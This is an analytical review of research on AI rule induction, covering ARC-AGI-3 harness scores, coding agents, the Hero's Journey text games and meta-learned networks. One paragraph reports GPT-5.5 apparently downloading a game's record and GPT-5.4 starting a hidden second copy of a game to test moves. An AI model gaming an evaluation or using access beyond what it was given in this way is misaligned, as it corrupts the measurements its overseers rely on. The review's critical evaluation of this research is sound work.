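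That article's headline needs a qualification, because Sol's 38.3% is for the public games, whereas the 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 appears to be an official score on the harder semi-private ones. With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which suggests how much the choice of games matters.

In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both ways and said it would report both kinds of score from then on. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also keeps its private reasoning and uses compaction. The scores on the semi-private games were:

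| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning made almost no difference to Astra's score. Even with the effort set to none, when Astra presumably had little private reasoning to keep, the adapter raised its score by more than 60 points. Lost reasoning therefore can't explain all of the improvement, and the fuller history may matter at least as much.

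Another odd result is that Astra did better under the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. With reasoning turned off, a model may work through the problem in its visible replies, which that harness preserves. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, but it would fit OpenAI's account.

The official scores rose quickly over the year:

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Provider Adapter |
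|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The December figures come from Faisal's account of ARC Prize's annual results. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%, which it had done by mid-November, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported. Under the Standard harness, it is 11 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. That harness measures both rule-finding and the ability to write notes that will still make sense to a reader who has forgotten everything else.

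Neither setup matches the conditions people played under. Participants had no notepad and couldn't run code, but they could remember their thinking from one key press to the next. The Provider Adapter is closer to human play in that respect, though it may also give a model a more exact record of past frames than any person could remember.

### Fewer actions than the median player

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient, because a model might finish a game but need far more exploration than a person. It now observes that once a frontier model has figured out a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

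Counting actions favours a solver that thinks a lot before it acts. Participants had limited time and earned $5 for finishing a game, however many keys they pressed, so it made sense for them to try things out rather than sit and think. They might have used fewer actions if each one had cost them money. Astra needs less evidence from the game than people used, which is what ARC Prize set out to measure, but people may need less than they used.

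Astra's best run cost $18,817 for the 55 games, or about $342 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid participants around $13 per game before bonuses.

Prior practice is harder to assess. The semi-private games are secret and have little overlap with the public ones, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised their solutions. But a developer could train a model on thousands of similar games, as the designers suspect happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, and it's impossible to tell from a score whether anyone did. People also had an advantage, since many of them must have played video games.

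Astra's notes are some evidence that it worked out rules instead of recognising solutions. In s5i5, a game with parts that turn and extend, it invented a shorthand. One note recorded the level, the direction of a hub and the length of each part, and another listed the next moves in order: extend part 8 to length 3, retract part 10 to length 2, shorten part 8 to length 1. In another game, it noted the turn number, its position, which way it was facing and that it was carrying nothing.

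Marcus (2026), who has argued for years that AI systems need symbolic models of the world, called this vindicating in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. But Marcus said that nobody knew how robust the ability was and expected trouble with open-ended real tasks. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is generally intelligent. ARC Prize's games are small and closed, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result.

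### Writing the rules as a program

An agent that can run code can write a game's rules as a program instead of as notes. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, describes a system that does this in four steps:

1. The agent writes Python code that reads the situation from a frame, predicts the result of each action, and checks whether the level is won.
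2. It replays all its past actions in the program and compares every predicted frame with the recorded one, cell by cell. If they differ, it revises the code.
3. It simplifies the program by replacing special cases with general rules.
4. It searches inside the program for a series of actions that wins, then carries out the plan in the real game. If a real frame differs from the prediction, it stops and goes back to the code.

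In the invented game, the agent might start with the rule that the first key moves the square one column to the right. The square begins in column 4:

| Press | Program predicts | Recorded frame |
|---|---|---|
| First | column 5 | column 5 |
| Second | column 6 | column 6 |
| Third | column 7 | column 6 |

The third row shows that the rule is wrong or incomplete. Column 7 contains a grey block, so the agent could add that grey blocks stop the square. It could also add that the third press never works. Both versions reproduce all three frames, so replaying the frames can't show which is right. That is why there is a third step, in which the agent favours one rule about all grey blocks over an exception for a particular press. Once the program is right, the agent can try thousands of routes in it without using any actions.

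The method uses the same propose, test and revise loop as the list functions, but the agent also has to collect the examples. With GPT-5.5, Rodionov's system finished 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.1%. The same model's official score was 0.43%, but that was on harder games and without code.

A follow-up tested which steps matter. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four versions of the agent. The first only had to describe the rules in words. The second also had to maintain a program, the third had to simplify it as well, and the fourth had to check it against all past frames. Their scores on the public games were:

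| Model and effort | Words | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

The version with checking came first every time, but each agent played each game only once, so chance could explain the smallest leads. That version also received ready-made templates, which may account for some of its advantage. Requiring a program did not reliably help on its own. Using a better model or more reasoning usually made a bigger difference than changing the method.

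With GPT-5.6 Sol, the version with checking finished every public level and scored about 99%. At maximum effort, the version that described the rules in words also finished every level, with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives a good reason to prefer programs, since nobody can run a prose rule against the record to see whether it fails. An earlier agent from that project had accumulated 2,416 prose memories and condensed them to 106. But a strong enough model seems able to do much of the checking without being told to. Rodionov's "words" version could also write short scripts, so the comparison doesn't show that code is unnecessary.

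There is another reason to be cautious about high scores on the public games. In an early version of Rodionov's setup, GPT-5.5 appears to have downloaded a record of the game it was playing, and GPT-5.4 apparently started a second copy of a game, where it could try moves that didn't count. Rodionov discarded those results and closed the loopholes. ARC Prize has also released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, to show that such a score can mean little. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) first ran each game once. If the score was below 80%, they reran the game with another model or a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, whereas people had only one attempt.

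Other agents focus on keeping a complete record. *PRO-LONG* (2026), by Alexis Fox and colleagues, stores every action and frame in a log that the model can search with code. One agent wrote a script that replayed the whole log to test its program modelling the game. When ARC Prize ran Astra with this system on tu93, a maze with guards and patrols, Astra first wrote a program for finding its way. It then added programs for combat and for predicting the patrols, and a tool to check its predictions against the real frames. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of a model and its tools, because the human participants had no tools.

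Small systems have made progress too. Tufa Labs won the 2026 offline contest for ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%. A year earlier, the same team won a preview contest with 12.58%, though that contest had only three hidden games. Its entry used a small network that learned which actions would change the picture. Frieder's system reached 75.56% on this year's public leaderboard with a compressed open model running on one graphics processor. It tries a few actions at a time and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the ideas it has ruled out. A list of rejected ideas might have helped GPT-5.5, which in May kept returning to the idea that it was playing some other game.

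## Text games in which the hidden rule must be used and then stated

### Reading about past quests

ARC-AGI-3 scores only what a player does, so a player who wins a level with a false idea of its rules is not penalized. Hero's Journey, which Zheng and colleagues released in June 2026, also requires players to state the rule. The olympiad's jury also gave marks for stating rules, and Beger and colleagues checked stated rules on ConceptARC.

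Each game is a quest to defeat a guardian. The player knows the guardian's class and role, such as ranger and berserker, but not which weapon will work. The clues are accounts of earlier quests, each listing a guardian's traits and the actions that defeated it. Four are decoys that follow no pattern. The player types one action at a time to go to the shop, buy a weapon, go to the guardian and fight. A player who chooses the wrong weapon has to go back and buy another.

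In four of the eight tasks, the hidden rule determines the weapon. The rules take four forms, shown here for two guardians ("chirurgeon" is an old word for a surgeon):

| Form | Rule | Ranger, berserker | Captain, chirurgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Class and role each add to the weapon's size | 2 + 1 = size 3 | 0 + 0 = size 0 |
| Compositional | Class sets the size and role sets the colour | colossal grey | standard purple |
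| Conditional | For rangers and merchants, role sets the size and the colour is crimson; for captains and minstrels, role sets the colour and the size is long | short crimson | long silver |
| Override | Class sets the size, but chirurgeons always need a great weapon | standard | great |

In the other four tasks, the rule determines an extra step, either performing a ritual or drinking a potion, before or after buying the weapon. The rules take the same forms as before. Under the compositional rule, for example, "ranger" means the step is a ritual and "berserker" means it comes after the purchase. Under the additive rule, each trait adds to the number of rituals.

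### When the accounts are enough

Suppose the rule is additive and the player has two accounts, one of a ranger prophet who needed a size 4 weapon and one of a merchant berserker who needed size 2. The player can infer almost nothing from these about a ranger berserker, because they don't show how much of the 4 came from "ranger" and how much from "prophet". Now suppose that in a third account a merchant prophet needed size 3. Comparing this with the first account shows that replacing a merchant with a ranger adds one to the size, so a ranger berserker needs 2 + 1 = 3.

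The third account works because it links the other two. If each class and role is a point, and each account is a line between a class and a role, an additive or compositional rule can be identified exactly when the lines connect all the points into one network. Connecting three classes and three roles takes at least five lines. The game supplies six accounts and tests the three remaining combinations.

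Under a conditional rule, each class must appear with at least two roles, or the player can't see which property of the weapon changes with the role. Under an override rule, the exceptional role must appear with at least two classes. If the only chirurgeon in the accounts were a ranger, the player couldn't tell whether the great weapon was for chirurgeons or for rangers.

### Two measures

The first measure is the success rate multiplied by the efficiency of the successful games. If there are *n* possible answers and the player succeeds on attempt *t*,

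efficiency = (*n*/*t* − 1)/(*n* − 1)

With five possible sizes, the first attempt earns 1, the second 0.375, the third 0.17 and the fifth 0. (Zheng and colleagues' own example gives 0.42 for the third attempt, apparently because they forgot to subtract the 1 in the numerator.)

A player who tries the answers in random order will sometimes be lucky, and on average scores

(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*)/(*n* − 1)

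This comes to 0.32 for five answers and 0.42 for three, so a player may score 0.4 without understanding the rule.

For the second measure, the player describes the rule, and a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, scores the description against the true rule. A description gets two points if it has the right structure, one if it is partly right (for example, it says that both traits matter but not how), and none if it is wrong. Two human raters agreed with the model's scores about as well as they agreed with each other.

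Each pair in the table gives success adjusted for wasted attempts, then the score for the stated rule, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The random-order column follows from the formula above.

| Task | Random order | People | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon, additive | 0.32 | 0.63 / 0.71 | 0.85 / 0.47 | 0.65 / 0.47 |
| Weapon, compositional | 0.23 | 0.75 / 0.79 | 0.91 / 0.80 | 0.93 / 0.60 |
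| Weapon, conditional | 0.29 | 0.57 / 0.64 | 0.38 / 0.20 | 0.35 / 0.00 |
| Weapon, override | 0.36 | 0.78 / 1.00 | 0.70 / 0.42 | 0.83 / 0.42 |
| Steps, additive | 0.42 | 0.61 / 0.71 | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.35 / 0.42 |
| Steps, compositional | 0.36 | 0.57 / 0.57 | 0.03 / 0.42 | 0.12 / 0.07 |
| Steps, conditional | 0.42 | 0.62 / 0.57 | 0.26 / 0.00 | 0.16 / 0.00 |
| Steps, override | 0.36 | 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.21 / 0.30 |
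| Average | 0.34 | 0.64 / 0.71 | 0.51 / 0.41 | 0.45 / 0.29 |

People led GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI and the best of the six tested, by 13 percentage points in using the rule and 30 in stating it. The 13-point lead comes entirely from the tasks about steps. On the weapon tasks, GPT-OSS-120B (0.71) and GPT-5.4-mini (0.69) averaged slightly higher than people (0.68). People's lead in stating the rule was much more consistent across tasks. Only GPT-OSS-120B matched them, and only on the compositional weapon task.

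### Knowing the step and failing to take it

On the tasks about steps, the models often did worse than a player choosing at random would. Failing to find the rule can't fully explain that. When Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-5.4-mini for the missing step, with one chance to answer and no game, it scored 27 points higher than in the game. On the weapon tasks, the difference was 10 points. The model often had the right answer but couldn't act on it over a series of actions. On the tasks about steps, Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model, instead scored 11 points higher in the game, where it had several attempts.

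People wasted actions too, even when they knew the rule. They mistyped names, went to the wrong place or tried things out. A second attempt always earns less than half of the full score, so small slips can lower the score a lot.

*IDEA* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem in an earlier set of text games. In one game, the player must make a target string of letters using a reactor that combines two strings by a hidden rule, such as inserting the shorter one into the middle of the longer one. GPT-4o succeeded in 30% of these puzzles even when told the rule, while people, who had to discover it, succeeded in 68%. Across all the games, when neither was told the rule, the 50 human participants solved 63% of their puzzles and GPT-4o solved 43%. GPT-4o's first guess at the rule was right about 30% of the time, compared with about 10% for people, but people were much better at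 improving a wrong guess.

Models can struggle to apply even a very simple rule to long inputs. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes a test in which Llama-3.1-70B had to say whether all the numbers in a list were positive. Prompting it to read from left to right and answer "false" if it met a counterexample helped with short and medium lists, but accuracy still collapsed as the lists grew longer.

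### Fewer accounts, made-up words and better prompts

To test whether models use the accounts to work out the rule, Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.4-mini between none and twice the minimum number needed. If the models do use them, scores should rise as the number of accounts approaches the minimum and then level off. This happened on four of the eight tasks.

In the conditional weapon task, the exception mentioned at the start, scores followed the odds of picking the right item by copying. With all the accounts, both models scored only slightly above the random-order figure.

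Replacing the ordinary words with made-up ones such as *krev_A* made almost no difference to GPT-5.4-mini's scores, while Qwen3.5-27B scored 13 points higher with made-up words on the weapon tasks. Strange words lowered scores in the respelled olympiad puzzles, but there the original words belonged to languages that models partly knew. In Hero's Journey, the designers deliberately ignored real-world associations, so a large opponent may need a small weapon, and knowing what "colossal" means doesn't help and may mislead.

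Zheng and colleagues also tried four prompting methods on GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.5-27B. A method from He et al., in which the model forms a hypothesis, plans around it and revises it after a failure, raised the average by 10 points. Hypothesis refinement, in which the model proposes several rules and checks each against the examples, raised it by 6. That method comes from *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (2023), a study in which language models were good at proposing rules but struggled to apply their own rules. A third method, which collects lessons from failed games, added 5 points. ReAct, which only has the model think before each action, added nothing, so the benefit probably came from checking and revising rules rather than from extra writing.

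The gains on the weapon tasks were sometimes large. For example, hypothesis refinement raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on the compositional task from 0.42 to 0.87. No method reliably helped with the tasks about steps.

### Seven people and some small models

The human baseline comes from only seven people, who played one version of each task, while each model played twenty. One person who missed a rule completely therefore lowered the human score for that task by 14 points. The 30-point lead in stating rules is probably too large to be explained by who took part, but the 13-point lead could easily be different with another seven people.

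The choice of models is a bigger problem for comparing people with AI in general, because none was among the strongest of mid-2026. OpenAI had already released the full GPT-5.4, which scores 86% on finding items in long texts, compared with 48% for the mini version, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4 mini and nano*.

The models also had little chance to think, whereas people could take their time. Each reply could contain at most 512 tokens, roughly a few paragraphs, and the instructions asked for the action before the reasoning. A model that doesn't reason privately before replying therefore had to choose an action before it could work anything out in writing. This may have applied to GPT-5.4-mini, because Zheng and colleagues give no reasoning setting for it and the default in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 mini* documentation is "none".

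Another test suggests that reasoning helps models considerably in stating rules. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) showed models three items, such as a bat, a bird and a tarsier, that belonged to a hidden category, such as animals. The models proposed further sets of three, learned whether each set fitted, and named the category once they were confident. GPT-5.2-Chat succeeded in 75% of the games and GPT-OSS-120B in 68%, but the best model without reasoning succeeded in only 41%. The smallest models did poorly even with reasoning, with GPT-5-Nano succeeding in 12% of the games. The test included no people, and it is easier in some ways than Hero's Journey because the models could guess again after a wrong answer and the categories were familiar.

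### Right answers without the right rule

In Hero's Journey, players who stated the rule well also tended to play efficiently. The rank correlation between the two was 0.85 for people and 0.54 for models. For models, it was 0.72 on the weapon tasks and 0.36 on the tasks about steps.

The two correlations aren't quite comparable, so they are weak evidence that people act on rules they can state and models often don't. The models' figure is based on 48 averages, one for each combination of model and task, while the human figure seems to be based on individual games. People also wrote down the rule after playing, when they had seen which choices worked, so a person who had just won at the first attempt had good reason to trust a hunch and write it down. The models' prompt for this question contained only the accounts.

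*MIRAGE* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) more directly tested the gap between using a rule and stating it, with short lists of numbers. For example, if the rule is to replace the first two numbers with the sum of the second and third, 3 4 7 becomes 11 11 7. After five examples, GPT-4o stated the right rule for 41% of the problems but gave the right output for a new list in 68%. For Claude 3.5, the figures were 44% and 79%.

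One explanation is that the output is easier to get right than the rule, since a rule must hold for every list and an output has to be correct for only one. Li and colleagues tried to exclude this by corrupting one example in each problem. Scores for rules and for outputs fell by similar proportions, so the models weren't guessing the outputs without using the examples. But this doesn't show that the two tasks are equally hard, because a partly correct rule can still produce the correct output.

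Another result from the same study is more convincing. When the researchers told GPT-4o to state a rule first and then apply it, the share of correct outputs fell from 76% to 56%, while the share of correct rules stayed at 46%. If GPT-4o had already been using the rules it could state, the instruction should not have reduced its correct outputs. Loo and colleagues found a smaller effect when they asked GPT-4 to state its rule for "wudsy" shapes while labelling them. Its accuracy fell by about five percentage points, both on the simpler rules and on the ones that compare objects.

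Li and colleagues think the models rely on similar examples instead. A model that has seen 3 3 7 become 10 10 7 can adjust that answer slightly to guess that 3 4 7 becomes 11 11 7. With lists of five numbers, GPT-4o got 84% of the outputs right when every example was very close to the test list, 66% when the examples were random, and 49% when they were all far from it. When it solved one list, it could also solve over 90% of the lists very close to it, but in some conditions only about half of those from the whole range.

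This is close to what the opening section called copying. However, the models date from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers couldn't test o1. They also didn't test people, who might find nearby examples helpful too.

### Rules that nobody can put into words

People, too, can follow rules they can't state. In experiments that the psychologist Arthur Reber began in the late 1960s, participants see strings of letters, such as *vttvtrm*, generated by hidden rules. They can then judge whether new strings follow the rules with well-above-chance accuracy, but they can't describe the rules. According to the survey *Unconscious knowledge*, people in one experiment were right 65% of the time when they said they were guessing, compared with 50% by chance.

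People who seem to have learned a rule might have learned only which fragments are common. *Implicit Learning of Recursive Context-Free Grammars* reports an experiment in which some test items broke the rules only in how elements far apart fitted together. Participants still learned the pattern, mostly without knowing it. When the researchers asked them to pick the item that broke the rules, they tended to pick the one that followed them.

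A solver that can't state a rule may still have learned it. The failure is stronger evidence that it hasn't when the rule is easy to put into words. A letter grammar is hard to describe even for someone who has it written down. The rule "class sets the size and role sets the colour" is short and uses words from the game, and most people who played efficiently could say something like it. A model that is fluent in English but can't state this rule has probably not represented it in that form.

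A model that plays correctly but can't state the hidden rule may be relying on something else that works. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (2024) trained GPT-3 to sort texts by hidden rules, which the model then described poorly. The researchers suggest that the training may only have added a simple mapping from the model's internal activity to a label, which the model would have no way to describe. They didn't test this, and it doesn't apply directly to Hero's Journey, where the model's weights stay fixed.

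The compositional tasks give the best evidence of whether a model has learned a rule, regardless of how well it states the rule, because the right answer never appears in the accounts. A player who needs a colossal grey weapon has seen colossal weapons and grey weapons but none that is both, so copying a whole answer must fail. GPT-5.4-mini still scored 0.93 on the weapon version, meaning it almost always chose correctly on the first attempt, while its stated rules scored only 0.60. It had some way of combining the two traits that its descriptions didn't fully capture.

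The same logic applies to the version about steps, but most of the models scored close to zero on it. For example, the accounts might show a ritual before the purchase, a ritual after it and a potion before it, while the new guardian requires a potion after the purchase. GPT-OSS-120B earned 0.42 for its stated rules but only 0.03 for its play. It may have tried the three sequences from the accounts first and reached the new one only on the fourth and last attempt, when success earns nothing, or it may never have tried the new one.

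## Networks trained on a known set of rules: how much coverage a new rule needs

The makers of commercial models keep their training data secret, so outsiders have to estimate training coverage indirectly, for instance by counting a language's speakers. Researchers who train their own networks choose every rule in the training data, so they know which rules are new to the network.

### Recalling a rule or working it out

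Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, used rules that multiply each input number by a hidden coefficient and add up the results. In the simplest case, with one input *x* and one coefficient *w*, the output is *w* × *x* plus a little random noise. Given the pairs (1, 1) and (2, 2), a good guess for the output when the input is 3 is about 3.

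In the experiment, each input was a list of eight numbers, so each rule had eight coefficients. The researchers drew *M* rules at random and trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on examples of those rules only. Each training sequence contained 16 input-output pairs that all followed one rule, and the network had to predict each output from the pairs before it. They then fixed the network's weights and tested it on newly drawn rules, so it could learn a new rule only from the examples it was given.

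An advantage of this set-up is that mathematics supplies the best possible predictor for two kinds of learner. One knows the *M* training rules and assumes that the current rule is among them. It averages their coefficients, giving more influence to rules that fit the examples:

*ŵ* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ exp(−*E*ᵢ/2σ²) / Σᵢ exp(−*E*ᵢ/2σ²)

Here *w*ᵢ stands for the coefficients of training rule *i*, *E*ᵢ is that rule's total squared error on the examples so far, and σ² is the variance of the noise, which was 0.25. The other learner assumes that any coefficients are possible, though very large ones are unlikely. Its best method is ridge regression:

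*ŵ* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + σ²*I*)⁻¹ *X*ᵀ*y*

where *X* contains the inputs, *y* the outputs, and *I* is the identity matrix. Both formulas follow from Bayes' rule, with different priors.

Suppose each rule has a single coefficient, which was 2 or −1 in training but is 1 in the new rule. After the pairs (1, 1) and (2, 2), the squared error is 5 for the coefficient 2 and 20 for −1. The first learner therefore weights them in the ratio e⁻¹⁰ to e⁻⁴⁰, so it settles on 2 and predicts 6 for the input 3. Ridge regression estimates the coefficient as 5/(5 + 0.25), or 0.95, and predicts 2.86. With more examples, the first learner becomes more certain of its wrong answer, while ridge regression gets closer to the correct answer, 3. By comparing the network with both predictors, the researchers could tell whether it was recalling a training rule or working out a new one.

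With up to about 64 training rules, the network behaved like the first predictor, doing as well as possible on the rules it had trained on but badly on new ones. As the number of rules grew, its predictions became more like those of ridge regression, and with 32,768 rules it matched ridge regression on new rules.

To find where the behaviour changed, Raventós and colleagues trained the network on more examples of the same rules. With up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) rules, the extra training made the network rely more on those rules. With 2¹⁵ or more, it brought the network closer to ridge regression, so the threshold lies between these two numbers. The training did not reward this change, because a predictor that knows only the training rules is by definition the best one for them. Above the threshold, the network did worse than that predictor on the training rules but far better on new ones.

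One explanation is that the network can't store thousands of rules precisely and instead stores a blurred version of each, which would help with similar new rules. The researchers tested this by blurring the first predictor's rules by the amount that worked best for new ones. The network still did better than that predictor, so blurred memory isn't the whole explanation.

The number of training rules needed also grew slowly, from roughly 2¹⁴ for rules with eight coefficients to 2¹⁵ for 16 and 2¹⁶ for 32. With 32 coefficients, there are 2³² possible combinations of positive and negative signs alone, and 2¹⁶ training rules can include at most one in 65,536 of them, so the network can't have relied on having seen something close to every rule.

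A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² rules. Making it deeper or wider raised the threshold, but extra width made no difference beyond a certain size. A larger network can apparently keep relying on the rules it was trained on even when there are more of them.

The new rules were new only in a narrow sense, because every rule was a weighted sum and the new ones came from the same distribution as the training rules. The network was like a solver who has learned from thousands of languages that plurals repeat a vowel and only has to find out which vowel. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested rules from outside the training distribution, using a measure of diversity other than the number of rules. As diversity increased, their transformers moved from a solution that worked only for the kinds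 of linear rule they had trained on to one that also worked for others.

### Learning "fep", "blicket" and "kiki"

People can't do regression with eight coefficients in their heads, so these experiments have no human baseline. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, gave people and a network a task that suits both. It uses a small invented language in which every instruction stands for a row of coloured circles. Four words name colours, and three others say what to do with them. The words and colours differed from person to person, but in one version *dax* is red, *wif* is green and *lug* is blue:

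| Instruction | Output | Meaning of the middle or last word |
|---|---|---|
| dax fep | red red red | repeat the colour three times |
| wif blicket dax | green red green | put the second colour between two copies of the first |
| dax kiki lug | blue red | swap what comes before and after |

*Kiki* also applies to whole phrases. To carry out "wif blicket dax kiki lug", a solver first works out "wif blicket dax", which is green red green, and then puts blue in front of it.

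Lake and Baroni recruited 30 people online and kept the 25 who passed attention checks. Participants studied 14 instructions with their outputs, then answered ten new ones with the examples still on the screen. They got 80.7% of the answers exactly right, and 72.5% when the answer was longer than any output in the examples.

In about a quarter of their errors, people gave one circle for each word, as if *fep* were another colour. In 23% of the errors involving *kiki*, they kept the colours in the order of the words, so "dax kiki lug" became red blue. Lake and Baroni then asked 29 other people to guess the meanings of invented instructions without any examples. Seventeen of them gave one circle per word, kept the order of the words and never used the same output twice. The errors in the main task therefore seem to come partly from preferences people already had.

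The network was a transformer with about 1.4 million parameters, tiny compared with language models. Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 invented grammars, each with its own colour words and three randomly built functions. For each grammar, it received some examples and had to carry out new instructions. Researchers call this meta-learning because the network is trained to learn new grammars rather than a single one. During the test, its weights stayed fixed and it received the same 14 examples as the people.

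In the most successful run, the network's most probable answer was right every time. When the researchers drew answers at random according to the network's probabilities, 82.4% were right, and 77.8% were right on longer outputs. These figures are close to the human ones, and the network made the same kinds of error as people. But Lake and Baroni had deliberately included such errors in its training, at about the rate people made them. The resemblance therefore shows that a network can imitate people's behaviour on this task, but it is weak evidence that the network learns as people do.

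GPT-4 did worse than people, with an accuracy of 58% according to Scientific American's *New Training Method Helps AI Generalize like People Do*. That appears to be its best result, since HotHardware's *AI Breakthrough Leaves ChatGPT In The Dust With Human-Like Cognitive Capabilities* reports that it failed between 42% and 86% of the time, depending on how the researchers presented the task. Nobody seems to have published a newer language model's score on this test. Current models would probably score well above 58%, because GPT-5.4-mini almost always combined two known traits correctly in a similar test from 2026, the compositional weapon task in *Hero's Journey*.

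Training a network on many tasks can also make it learn like people in other ways. In *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, a network trained this way learned to handle combinations of colours and animals that its examples didn't include. Like people, it did better when related examples were grouped together than when they were mixed.

### Just outside the practised range

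Lake and Baroni also tried their method on two existing tests. One, SCAN, requires turning commands into actions, so that "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. In one version, the training data contains "jump" only once, by itself, and the test asks for commands such as "jump around right twice". An ordinary transformer failed on 99.27% of these. After practice in which the meanings of words kept changing, a network of the same design failed on only 0.22%.

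Even with this practice, the network failed every time it needed a longer sequence of actions than those in training. In the other test, COGS, which asks for the logical form of English sentences, it failed every item of three kinds, all with new and more complex sentence structures. Changing the meanings of words gives a network no practice with longer sequences or new structures. Lake and Baroni accept that their method doesn't automatically extend to forms of generalisation that the network hasn't practised.

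In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) tested how far a rule can be from the training rules before the network fails. They changed the number of times that *fep* repeats a colour. The functions in the network's training had produced between two and eight circles. The network could learn to repeat a colour between two and eight times, though less reliably as the number rose. It couldn't learn to repeat a colour nine times, or to give it just once, unchanged. With these two rules, it failed even to copy answers that were printed among its examples.

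The limit of eight might be partly due to output length, since the network had never produced more than eight circles. But output length can't explain another failure. Goodale and Mascarenhas trained new versions of the network, one of them without any functions that produce four circles. Its training included functions that produce three and five, but it couldn't reliably learn to repeat a colour four times.

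The network also made errors within the range it had practised. Using the grammar from the human experiment, the researchers generated 100 new instructions and tried each with every assignment of colours to words. The network got 51 instructions right under every assignment and 25 wrong under every assignment. Its success on the other 24 depended on which word stood for which colour, which should make no difference to someone who had grasped the rules. On one instruction that combined all three functions, it was right 62% of the time when the colour that had appeared only by itself was green, but 16% of the time when that colour was yellow.

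Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, examined how new the test grammars were. Of the 200 grammars that Lake and Baroni had set aside to check the network during training, 179 used a combination of functions that had already occurred in the training grammars with different words attached. A network could therefore have done well on most of them by recognising the combination and working out which word named which function. On its three worst test grammars, the network answered only 41%, 52% and 54% of the questions correctly. In the worst case, it often treated a word for "twice" as if it meant "three times", although this contradicted one of the examples.

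This network had to answer immediately, so unlike reasoning models, it couldn't check a rule against the examples and revise it. Woydt and colleagues consider this kind of checking essential. Its failures are therefore better evidence about small networks that answer immediately than about the language models of late 2026.

Nobody has tested people on the new questions. Goodale and Mascarenhas expect that people who had learned "three times" and "five times" would have no trouble with "four times", which seems right. It is harder to predict how well people would do on the longer combinations, because they made errors on about a fifth of the original questions.

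### Chess on strange boards

Chess lets researchers estimate how well a commercial model's training data covers a position without seeing the data. Players have recorded and discussed some positions thousands of times, while almost every random arrangement of pieces is new. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) asked several models for the best move in 1,500 positions in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*. A third were openings that occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. Another third came from ten random moves by each side and didn't occur in the database. For the rest, the researchers placed the kings and up to ten other pieces per side at random.

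The percentage of illegal moves rose sharply as positions became less familiar. The GPT-5 figures count moves that the model wrote as a start and end square, and the others count moves in standard chess notation:

| Model | Known openings | After random moves | Randomly placed pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |
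| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking off | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

Claude's last figure is partly due to a length limit, which cut off 200 of its 500 answers. Without those answers, the figure would be 54.3%.

GPT-5's legal moves were also worse on the random boards. With moderate reasoning, its average legal move lost the equivalent of 0.09 of a pawn in known openings and 1.86 pawns on the random boards. With little reasoning, its legal moves on the random boards were no better than legal moves chosen at random.

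This experiment tested how well models apply rules they already know. The models had learned the rules of chess in training, and the prompt contained a position but no examples. The study therefore doesn't directly show how well they would infer the rules of an unfamiliar game. It is relevant to the second part of rule induction, applying a rule to new cases. Early models also had trouble with this part when working with rearranged alphabets.

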